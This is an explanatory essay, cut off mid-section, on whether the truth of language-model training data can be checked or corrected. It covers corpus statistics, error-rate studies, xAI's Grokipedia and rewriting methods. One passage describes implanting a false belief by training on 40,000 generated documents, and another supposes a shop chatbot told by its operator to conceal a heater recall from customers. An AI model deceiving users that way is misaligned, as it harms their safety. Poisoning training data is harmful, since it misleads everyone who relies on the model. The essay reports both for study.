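# Verifying the truth of AI training data: whether it can be done at scale, and whether developers should try

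## What a language model's training data contains

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely piece and adding it to the text. Developers train the model by having it practise this prediction on an enormous body of existing writing, called the corpus, which consists mostly of pages from the public web. Nobody has checked the corpus for truth. Some of its statements are false, and models repeat some of those. What developers can and should do about this depends on what the text is like and how a model learns from it.

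### Learning by prediction

A model reads and predicts tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that predicting the next token is a very general skill, since a program that can continue "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is..." can translate.

During training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next in the text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the loss, −log p, as small as possible on average. Suppose a corpus completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" the tenth time. A model that gives "Canberra" probability p and "Sydney" the rest has an average loss of −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. The model that best fits this corpus therefore says "Sydney" one time in ten, because the loss depends on how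 often each answer appears in the corpus and not on which is true. Real models also use the surrounding text, which changes the probabilities, so "Canberra" is more likely in an encyclopedia than in a holiday blog. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that this objective produces some errors even when the training data contains none.

This first and largest stage is pretraining. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples they have chosen and on rewards, often derived from people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. They have far more control over these examples than over the pretraining data, which they take more or less as they find it on the web.

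### How much text there is

FineWeb is one of the few large corpora whose makers have explained every step of how they built it. Penedo and colleagues began with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. Filtering out adult sites, non-English pages and repetitive text left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 20 trillion, and further rules, such as dropping pages that contain the filler text "lorem ipsum", brought the total to 15 trillion. None of these rules tests whether a statement is true. Many developers also use small models called quality classifiers, which score each page for traits such as educational value. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read FineWeb once, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

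Other open corpora are similar in size. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues, 2025) started from 248.4 billion raw pages and kept 23.6 billion. Those pages contain 24 trillion tokens, or roughly a thousand per page. Commercial developers mostly keep the contents of their corpora secret.

### How text stands to truth

*Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and Hojel and colleagues label page types that range from news and encyclopedia entries to poems, eBay listings and garbled machine output. Neither scheme sorts text by its relation to truth, but the range of page types shows that "true or false?" is often the wrong question to ask about a page.

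| Kind of text | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | *The Karate Kid* opened in June 1984. | Release records |
| Claim true only at a date | The United Kingdom belongs to the European Union. | The calendar: true until 31 January 2020 |
| Contested claim | Raising the minimum wage costs jobs. | Evidence that experts read differently |
| Opinion | The 2010 remake is better than the original film. | Nothing beyond the writer's taste |
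| Fiction | Every robot obeys the Three Laws of Robotics. | True only inside Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Reported speech | The minister said the bridge was safe. | Whether the minister said so, whatever the state of the bridge |
| Text that asserts nothing | A block of code, a menu, "click here" | Nothing to settle |

A single page usually mixes several of these. A newspaper report may contain a date, two quotations and a columnist's aside, and an article debunking a rumour has to repeat it. Since the model learns to predict the words, an accurate quotation of a false claim trains it to produce the claim as well as to attribute it.

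Dates cause a subtler problem, because FineWeb can contain copies of one page from different years, each correct on the day it was crawled. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each of the 96 snapshots, because removing them across all snapshots at once had hardly improved their test models.

A language model can also present fiction as fact. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics. The laws come from Asimov's stories, which contain no error that an editor could correct. GPT-3's mistake was to apply them to real AI systems.

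People disagree even about how to sort pages into kinds. Hojel and colleagues had six people, in two groups of three, label 1,150 pages by subject, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, and each of the six agreed more with two language models than with the other people. Whether a page is true is presumably harder to label than any of those four properties.

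### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

People who say they want a "truthful" model may mean one that is factually accurate, honest, or calibrated. A model is factually accurate to the degree that its statements are true. It is honest if it states what it internally represents as true and does not try to mislead. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true.

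A model can be honest and still be wrong if its training data is false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to implant a false belief in a model. A language model writes 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, that treat a falsehood as settled, and researchers then train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. In one case, the documents said that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they actually rejected. If the implant works, the model will tell a user who asks about the vote that the ban passed. It is repeating what it learned in training, not trying to deceive anyone. If it also expresses great confidence, it is badly calibrated on this point too.

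Suppose an operator tells its shop assistant chatbot to protect sales of a certain heater. When asked in a neutral setting, the underlying model correctly names the month in which the manufacturer recalled the heater, but the chatbot tells a customer that it knows of no safety problem. It could also mislead the customer without saying anything false, for instance by replying only that the heater passed its tests before going on sale. Correcting the training pages about heaters would not prevent either reply, because the model has already learned about the recall.

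TruthfulQA, the source of the robot example, tests for what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, false answers that are likely *because* the training text makes them likely. This is different from measuring honesty. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tried a first batch on GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned to multiply reliably, but it said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it had learned that claim from its training text. Only the largest of four versions of GPT-3 gave the mirror answer, and the larger models in the study generally did worse.

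An answer counts as truthful on this test if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. GPT-3's best result, now dated, was 58% truthful answers, against 94% for a human participant, but only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative. A model that represents the mirror superstition as true fails the question in the same way as one that represents it as false but gives the popular answer anyway. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, given the state of interpretability research at the time, it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer. The test therefore measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions, and is only indirect evidence of whether it is honest.

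It also gives a first hint of how hard checking is. An outside reader, shown 100 of the questions with one true and one false answer to each, disagreed with the authors on 7% of them, even though the questions were short and the authors had written them carefully and supplied sources. The authors suspect that some of the disagreements were the reader's mistakes.

### How much of the text is false

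Direct measurements are scarce. One comes from a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026). Yang trained a model to write new web-like documents modelled on real ones, to stretch a limited supply of text. To find out how many errors the synthetic documents contained, Yang used a language model to sort 10,000 documents from each of three sources into three categories. The sources were real web text, synthetic text generated from 10 billion tokens of real text (the "200B-scale" run), and synthetic text generated from 50 billion (the "1T-scale" run). One category, "factuality undefined", covers pages that are mainly opinion or that concern private, obscure or unverifiable things, such as a blogger's memories of an aunt.

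| Source | Factuality undefined | No factual error | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Synthetic, 200B-scale | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
| Synthetic, 1T-scale | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

The judge classed nearly a third of the real pages as uncheckable. Among the checkable pages, 2.6% of the real ones contained an error, compared with 23% and 12.7% of the synthetic ones. Even 1.81% of a collection the size of Essential-Web would be about 430 million documents.

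According to *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), the paper behind this part of the thesis, the real pages came from a filtered web corpus called DCLM, whose standard version keeps only the top tenth of pages by a classifier's score. The figure for unfiltered text could well be different, and one would guess higher.

The judge is a bigger source of doubt. It gave one verdict per document, and its instructions set no threshold for how much error makes a page "non-factual". A thousand-token page can contain dozens of claims, so a sound article with one wrong date might have received either label. The judge also had no search engine or reference work, so it had to rely on the document and what it had learned in training. It will therefore pass a misconception that is common enough on the web for it to have learned as fact.

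In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Most of the errors were small, such as Washington State for Oregon State, two tons for twenty thousand, or "per barrel" for "per gallon". They then planted errors of the same sorts in news text and asked models to mark the wrong words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F1 score of 52%, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. This score may understate how well models can judge training data, because marking the exact words is harder than giving a verdict on a page, the text was Japanese, and stronger models have appeared since. But a judge without reference works would miss small errors like these, which suggests that Yang's 1.81% is too low.

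False alarms push the other way. When errors are rare, a few of them distort the total badly: if the judge wrongly condemned just 1 sound page in 100, that alone would account for more than a third of the real pages it flagged. One of the errors listed in the thesis looks like such a case. A synthetic advertisement describes the glue brand UHU as owned by Bolton Adhesives "in the Netherlands", and the list objects that UHU is based in Germany. Both can be so. People make the same sort of call: the readers in *DeepStress* (2026), who judged documents that a model had written to be either factual or non-factual, matched the intended label 85.5% of the time and tended to reject documents meant to be factual. (Some of those may really have contained mistakes.)

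Counting the errors on each page, instead of rejecting whole pages, would help with the threshold problem. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini-3-Flash to count the incorrect claims in each document in part of a 400-billion-token corpus. The count still depends on which facts the model has learned.

So the 1.81% deserves little weight as an absolute figure. The ranking of the three sources is more reliable, because the same judge read all of them under the same instructions. The gap may still be somewhat inflated, because an invented football transfer is easier to spot than a misplaced zero.

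### Four responses

People have proposed four policies for a corpus of this kind. Some would remove or rewrite false statements before a model learns them. Others would leave the falsehoods in, arguing that a model has to see false claims to recognise and answer them. A third group would record who said what, and when, and let the model learn from that record without anyone judging the content. A fourth holds that developers should not rule on truth at all, because nobody should have that power over what so many people read.

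## The case for correcting the data

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, announced that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage", Ngo (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. He also asked users of X to supply "divisive facts" for the retraining, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. That request raises the question of who should decide what counts as an error, but the argument for correcting training data does not depend on Musk or Grok.

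The argument for correcting the data is that models learn to match it, errors included. Suppose one in ten of the pages that name Australia's capital says it is Sydney. If an editor corrects those pages, the model that best fits the corpus gives "Canberra" every time, and so does every later model that learns from the same corpus. If developers correct the model's answers instead, they have to catch "Sydney" whenever it comes up.

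Developers can try to remove unwanted behavior in post-training. The Meta paper *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often too late, because the patterns a model learns in pretraining largely determine what it can do afterwards, and later training is not guaranteed to undo them. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about why current models still get facts wrong.

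They also point out that a finished model has been trained on the whole corpus and can draw on all of it when editing a single document. A new model trained on the "Sydney" page early has no other pages to compare it with, whereas the editing model has already been trained on the other nine. Such editing takes a lot of computation but is possible. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Recycling the Web* that generating 100 billion tokens with a model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) takes about 88,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Generating as much text as FineWeb contains, 15 trillion tokens, would take 150 times as long, or about four weeks on 20,000 such chips.

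### What xAI has done

Musk described the procedure in more detail at the All-In Summit in September 2025, saying that Grok checks what in a page is true, partly true, false or missing, and then rewrites the page. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying that this applies to books, PDFs and websites as well as Wikipedia, and that Grok uses a lot of computation to reason about each source.

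The visible result is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI opened on 27 October 2025. Musk said that xAI had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia's articles often copied Wikipedia almost entirely and were error-prone where they differed from it. A year after the launch, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) still reported many errors, but credited Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. On this evidence, Grok is better at "adding missing information" than at "deleting errors".

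Whether xAI has retrained Grok on corrected text is harder to establish. The company, which now publishes as SpaceXAI, has released several documents about its data:

- Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records the company's statement that it crawls the web, licenses data and uses models to generate more.
- SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists publicly available data, data generated internally and data to which the company has secured rights.
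- The summary that European law requires, which SpaceXAI (2026) updated in August for Grok 4.6, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes a diverse corpus of publicly available information.

"Data generated internally" could include a rewritten corpus, but it could equally mean worked solutions to mathematics problems. xAI does not appear to have described a corrected corpus publicly, or published a comparison of Grok models trained with and without one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported when Grok 4.5 came out that Musk still promotes the model as "maximally truth-seeking". But the training data he discussed with SpaceX employees in August 2026 was the company's own, according to Hong's *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (2026). Evidence on whether correction works has to come from research groups that published their experiments.

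### Rewarding the model for accuracy during pretraining

Tan and colleagues used a strong model's judgement in pretraining, a method they call self-improving pretraining. They applied it to a small Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

The method cuts a stream of web text into chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The current chunk is the *suffix*, and the text leading up to it is the *prefix*. To improve factuality, Tan and colleagues replaced next-token prediction with the following steps:

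1. The model reads the prefix and writes 16 continuations of its own, each 128 tokens long.
2. A judge model reads the prefix, the human suffix and one continuation at a time. It gives each continuation a factuality score *f*: 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.
3. The same judge compares the continuations with one another, two at a time, for coherence and general quality. Sixteen continuations make 120 pairs, and the share of its comparisons that a continuation wins is its quality score *q*.
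4. The reward is *f* + *q*. The training procedure takes the continuations with the highest and lowest rewards and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

They repeated this for 2,000 updates, each covering 256 prefixes. For comparison, they continued ordinary pretraining from the same starting model on the same collection of web text.

| Test | Who grades it | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
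|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, summaries | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| HaluEval, questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Answer key | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | Answer key | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
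| Weighted average | | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The average score rose by 15.3 points, compared with 1.7 from further training on ordinary text. But GPT-OSS-120B both assigned the rewards and graded five of the seven tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly. The two TruthfulQA results are safer evidence because they use a fixed answer key. The gain was 5.3 points on MC1, where the model must give its highest probability to the one true answer among several, and 6.6 points on MC2, which measures the share of probability it puts on true answers. Random guessing would score about 22% on MC1, so the method raised the model's score on that test from about chance to slightly above it.

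Part of the gain could also come from style. The judge preferred the new model's continuations to the starting model's 84% of the time on general quality, which includes coherence. Rambling text tends to contradict itself, and the judge counts contradictions as hallucinations. The judge is also instructed to penalise only statements that are clearly false, self-contradictory or impossible, so a model can raise its factuality score by making fewer checkable claims.

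A bigger limitation for the case for correction is that the judge compares the continuations with human text that its instructions describe as "assumed accurate". Suppose the human text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A continuation that also gives Sydney counts as correct. One that gives Canberra directly contradicts the human text, which the instructions list as a sign of a definite hallucination. The judge might still accept it, because the instructions also allow it to rely on its general knowledge. Either way, the method checks the model against the corpus without checking the corpus itself. Nobody altered a sentence of the training text in the factuality experiment.

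Tan and colleagues came closer to correcting data in a separate experiment on safety. A rewriting model replaced unsafe suffixes with safe ones but left the unsafe prefixes alone, so that the model in training would learn to continue unsafe text safely. A model they trained from scratch on the rewritten suffixes, with ordinary next-token prediction and no judge, scored 96.7 on safety tests, against 85.2 for one trained on the originals. This is encouraging for correction, because editing the text was enough to change the model's behaviour. However, a rewriter can usually recognise a threat or an insult from the words alone, while a sentence that names Sydney as Australia's capital reads just as well as one that names Canberra. Tan and colleagues did not try the same method on false suffixes. They also did not test whether correcting facts early works better than correcting them late, since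 the model in their factuality experiment had already finished its first pretraining.

### Rewriting discarded web pages

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the training text itself, with a method they call REWIRE. They wanted more good text, because developers throw away up to 99% of what they crawl from the web, and the supply of new human writing is not keeping up with the computing power available to train on it.

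Nguyen and colleagues began with web pages that had passed some basic rules, such as limits on repetition. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, to treat each page as another assistant's draft, work out its purpose, plan like an expert in the subject, and write a version with better formatting, deeper reasoning and no digressions. The prompt includes instructions to use details from the original "whenever they are useful" and to write at least as much as the original, but no instruction to check whether anything in the original is true. They then used a quality classifier to select the top tenth of the rewrites, which they mixed in equal parts with the top tenth of the original pages. About 82% of the added documents came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded.

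Models that learned from the mixture did better on tests of factual accuracy than models that learned only from the best original pages:

| Model size and training text | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, originals only | 0.185 | 0.324 | 0.440 |
| 3 billion parameters, originals and rewrites | 0.213 | 0.355 | 0.457 |
| 7 billion parameters, originals only | 0.234 | 0.361 | 0.513 |
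| 7 billion parameters, originals and rewrites | 0.266 | 0.406 | 0.543 |

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the rewrites were truer than the pages they replaced. They acknowledge that rewriting may put more hallucinations into the training text, and they leave filters for truthfulness to future work.

Repetition could explain some of the gain. Both 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 138 billion tokens, but the one with only original pages went through 34.5 billion tokens four times, while the other went through 69 billion twice. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a third model on twice as many original pages. It scored 0.425 on their main measure, an average over 22 general tasks, compared with 0.420 for the smaller set of originals and 0.445 for the mixture. Less repetition therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement on those tasks. They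 report no such comparison for TruthfulQA.

Another explanation is that the small model learned from the large one. In one of the published examples, the original page is spam, made up of random words ("Towney evil eye encode, his remedy twice as fast") and search phrases about inserting Excel files into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The rewrite is a guide with three numbered methods. Practically everything in it came from what Llama had learned in training, including a statement that cells pasted from Excel turn into a static image. In the Windows version, they normally arrive as an editable table. In another example, about surgery without blood transfusions, the rewrite mostly paraphrases the page but adds that avoiding transfusions lowers the risk of complications. That may well be right, but the rewriter did not look it up.

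### Building the corpus from Wikipedia

A developer could generate the whole corpus from a source that people already trust, instead of repairing web data. *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of the articles come from a list of the most important subjects, which Wikipedia's editors maintain.

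One helper model reads a passage and writes a question about it, varying the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of person asking. A second is given the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes an answer along with the reasoning that leads to it. Each passage goes through this process about a hundred times. One question in five has no straightforward answer because it has a false premise, makes no sense or is ambiguous, and the right response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge. The reasoning also contains symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

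To measure factual precision, the researchers asked their models "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects from the Wikipedia collection. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each reply into individual facts and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision is S / (S + C), where S is the number of facts the article supports and C is the number it contradicts. The formula leaves out facts the article neither supports nor contradicts.

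The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 79.3%, against 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as much text. The largest SYNTH model scored 81.7%, about the same as two web-trained models of the same general design (82.6% and 82.9%), although it was trained on far less text than either. The paper's summary overstates the result by ranking SYNTH models first on precision at every size.

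The training text had covered these 500 subjects a hundred times, so the researchers repeated the test with 600 Wikipedia articles from outside the collection. They compared their largest model with OLMoE, the web-trained model that had scored 82.6%.

| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SYNTH model | In the collection | 19.8% | 81.8% |
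| Largest SYNTH model | Outside it | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE | In the collection | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE | Outside it | 7.2% | 81.1% |

The high precision depends on what the model was trained on and does not carry over to other subjects. Training on awkward questions did help, since the model declined to answer two-thirds of the time on unfamiliar subjects. But when it did answer, more than a third of the checkable facts were wrong.

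The certainty symbols carry some information too. When uncertain marks outnumbered certain ones in the largest model's reasoning, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In the 600-million-parameter model, the share fell only from 0.44 to 0.40, and in the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, it did not change.

Another experiment in *It's All Training* helps to separate truth from style. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model, otherwise identical to the SYNTH model, on English Wikipedia itself, then gave it some post-training so that it could answer questions at all. It averaged 10.2% on eight tests with open-ended questions, while the SYNTH model averaged 24.3%. Wikipedia can hardly be less true than text that models generated from it, so the difference must come mostly from how SYNTH presents its facts, as questions and answers with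 reasoning, and from how often it returns to a limited set of subjects.

In the other experiment, they retrained the SYNTH model on the same questions and answers but without the reasoning. Its recall of facts hardly changed, but its TruthfulQA score dropped from 42.6% to 33.5%, even though the answers in the training text were just as true. They ran each version only once, and they scored TruthfulQA differently from Tan and Nguyen, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, if a change in format alone can move a TruthfulQA score by nine points, the gains of three to seven points from self-improving pretraining and REWIRE are weak evidence that truer text was responsible.

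A cleaner test would have an editor rewrite the same pages twice in the same style, once fixing the errors and once leaving them in. Researchers would then train one model on each version. None of these papers includes that experiment, so the gain from correction alone remains unknown.

### Can an editor correct what it has learned wrongly?

The obvious objection to this approach is that the editor model itself learned from the uncorrected web. If the Australian example were reversed, with Sydney given as the capital on nine pages in ten, the editor would probably have learned the error and would "correct" the tenth page. Every page would then be wrong, and the next model would have no correct page to learn from. Grok is in this position with Wikipedia. Musk wants Grok to correct it, but Prospect notes that Grok, like virtually all language models, depends heavily on Wikipedia for its training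 data.

The objection is much weaker for scattered mistakes than for popular misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA. If one page gives the wrong year for a battle and fifty give the right one, an editor that has read them all is well placed to fix it. Most of the errors in the Nikkei corrections were roughly of this kind.

Editors also introduce errors. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes finding one in the Grokipedia article about her. Grok had drawn on written testimony to Congress that contained a false claim about her work. It also falsely added that she had been involved in Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a claim the testimony did not make. Grok fixed the errors about two weeks after she reported them.

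A little algebra shows how careful an editor has to be. Let *e* be the share of claims that are false to begin with, *f* the share of false claims that the editor fixes, and *b* the share of true claims that it spoils. After editing, the share of false claims is *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*b*. That is an improvement only if

*b* < *fe* / (1 − *e*).

In Yang's count, 2.6% of the checkable web pages contained an error. If an editor repaired half of those pages, it would have to introduce errors into fewer than 1.3% of the sound ones to reduce the total number of pages with errors. The rarer errors are, the lower this limit becomes. Far more than 1.3% of Yang's own synthetic documents contained errors, although the model was writing new documents, which is riskier than editing existing ones. A model is also likely to repeat a mistake wherever the subject comes up, so its mistakes may do more harm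 than the same number of unrelated human ones.

One reply is to make the editor stay close to its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a rewriting model with a reward for faithfulness. A rephrased page has to pass three tests: its meaning must be similar enough to the original's, a second model must judge its structure intact, and it may be at most 1.25 times as long. Failing any test reduces the faithfulness reward to zero. For pages that change form, such as an article rewritten as a list of questions and answers, a small model judges whether the content is faithful. Its judgments matched a larger model's labels 95% of the time in validation.

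This keeps out the editor's own mistakes fairly well, but it preserves those in the original. If a page wrongly says Sydney, a faithful rewrite will too. Faithfulness suited Yu and Xiong's purpose, which was to get more use out of a limited supply of text. They estimate that their rewrites substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating the originals did. Since the method is meant to add no outside information and isn't designed to remove errors, this is more evidence that rewriting helps models for reasons other than making the text more accurate.

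A model that corrects a page needs a good basis for its changes other than its own memory. In arithmetic, it can calculate. SYNTH's arithmetic problems came from about 3,000 templates, with the numbers changed and the answer recomputed each time, so a model's mistaken belief could not affect the result. For facts about the world, the model can consult a reference work, as SYNTH's answer-writing model does when it works from a Wikipedia passage. The model can still misread the passage, and any mistake in Wikipedia goes into the corpus, where the precision test would count it as correct because that test also uses Wikipedia. But an outside reader can at least trace the mistake to a particular article, and Wikipedia's editors can fix it.

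CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok now both proposes most of the changes to Grokipedia and decides on them, whereas a Wikipedia editor who makes a mistake has to answer to other people. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes a period of months when even this process stopped. Grok has since begun reviewing articles again, according to Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

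Musk would presumably reply to this objection that Grok reasons at length about each page and does not just recall what it has read. Reasoning can expose a contradiction between two pages, or a date that cannot be right. Stronger models should be better at this, and the models used as editors in the published experiments are well behind the best models of late 2026. But if the only page that mentions a bridge says it opened in 1931 when it opened in 1932, reasoning will not reveal the error. The editor needs a second source, and much of the web covers matters that have only one.

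## The case for leaving falsehoods in

Some people think a model would be worse if every false sentence in its training data were corrected, so that no page gave Sydney as Australia's capital, for example. They argue that the model would be less able to predict what mistaken people say and to answer them, and that it might never develop an internal distinction between true and false statements. The last argument is the least obvious, and researchers have studied it in the most detail.

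### Predicting and answering people who are wrong

Some of the text a model has to predict, and some of the questions it has to answer, come from people who are mistaken. If a user asks which suburb of Sydney houses the Australian parliament, a good answer has to identify the mistake. A maths tutor needs to recognise when a pupil is adding fractions by adding the denominators, and a historian of chemistry needs to know what believers in phlogiston expected to find when they burned things.

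A model could learn much of this from true sentences *about* false beliefs, such as "Many visitors assume that Sydney is the capital". So the argument supports keeping information about errors, but not necessarily leaving the errors unmarked. But written descriptions of misconceptions cover only a small part of what people get wrong. In conversation, mistakes also come up in passing, half stated and mixed with truths, and a model trained only on tidy descriptions of errors may handle them badly.

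One experiment gives some support to this worry. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on strings of symbols that followed an artificial grammar. They then gave each model the beginning of a string, with about 15% of the symbols replaced at random, and checked whether its continuation fit the original beginning. Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Models trained on data that included damaged strings succeeded between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error, and damaging a tenth of the strings was enough.

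Training on the errors also had a drawback. The models learned what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch", meaning that they mostly continued correctly after a correct beginning but kept making mistakes after a damaged one. The high scores appeared only when the researchers made the models favour their most probable next symbols. Grammar is also an easier case than fact, because the surrounding symbols reveal an error.

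### Do falsehoods cluster?

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have found that a flat boundary in this space often has true statements on one side and false ones on the other. The same boundary can work for both arithmetic ("2 + 2 = 4") and geography ("The capital city of France is Rome"). The direction that crosses the boundary is called a truth direction. Its existence is puzzling because nobody labels statements as true or false for the model during pretraining.

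*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model separates true statements from false ones because doing so helps it predict text. The paper's truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

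As evidence, they analysed 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 articles, which they describe as news. Of these mentions, 2.1% were labelled certainly false. If false mentions were scattered independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

However, the labels record whether a text says an event happened, not whether the text is correct. They come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone, without outside knowledge. A "certainly false" event is one that the text says did not happen. In the sentence "The army never attacked the city", the attack gets this label even if the sentence is true. An accurate article about a cancelled festival could contain a dozen such events. The figures show that events reported as not happening cluster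 in articles, but they do not show whether errors do. They are poor evidence for the hypothesis, though it is still plausible because conspiracy sites, for example, publish many false claims together.

### What it is worth to track truth

Ravfogel and colleagues created artificial training data to find out what would follow if the hypothesis were right. Each example has two subjects, *x* and *x′*, each followed by an attribute, *y* and *y′*, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from a list of *A* attributes. The researchers asked how much better a model can predict *y′* if it has worked out whether the first fact is true.

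1. Suppose the model knows all the facts but ignores whether the first one was true. Its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*A* and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/*A*. When *A* is large, its average loss is close to −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log *A*.
2. Suppose instead that the model tracks whether the example is true. In a true example it predicts *y′* with certainty, at a loss of zero. In a false one it can only spread its probability evenly, at a loss of log *A*. The average is (1 − ρ) log *A*.
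3. The difference between the two is the gain from tracking truth:

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits. It is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. At ρ = 0.999 it is about 0.01 bits, and at ρ = 1 it is zero, because a model trained only on true examples has no variation in truth to track.

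In this artificial world, the two facts in an example are always both true or both corrupted. Real text is much less consistent. In the article data, an event that accompanies a "false" one is false only about 4% of the time. If those figures are accurate, knowing whether one event is true would save about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched. The savings would add up over a page with dozens of claims, and would be larger on a site that is wrong about most things. Still, a model gains far more from tracking truth in the artificial world than it probably would on an ordinary page.

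### How a truth direction formed

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on examples from this world. Their main model had a single layer. Its training data covered 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. Throughout training, they tested whether a linear classifier could tell true examples from false ones using only the model's internal activity.

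The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, but it still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty then, even after a false first fact. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly at around 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

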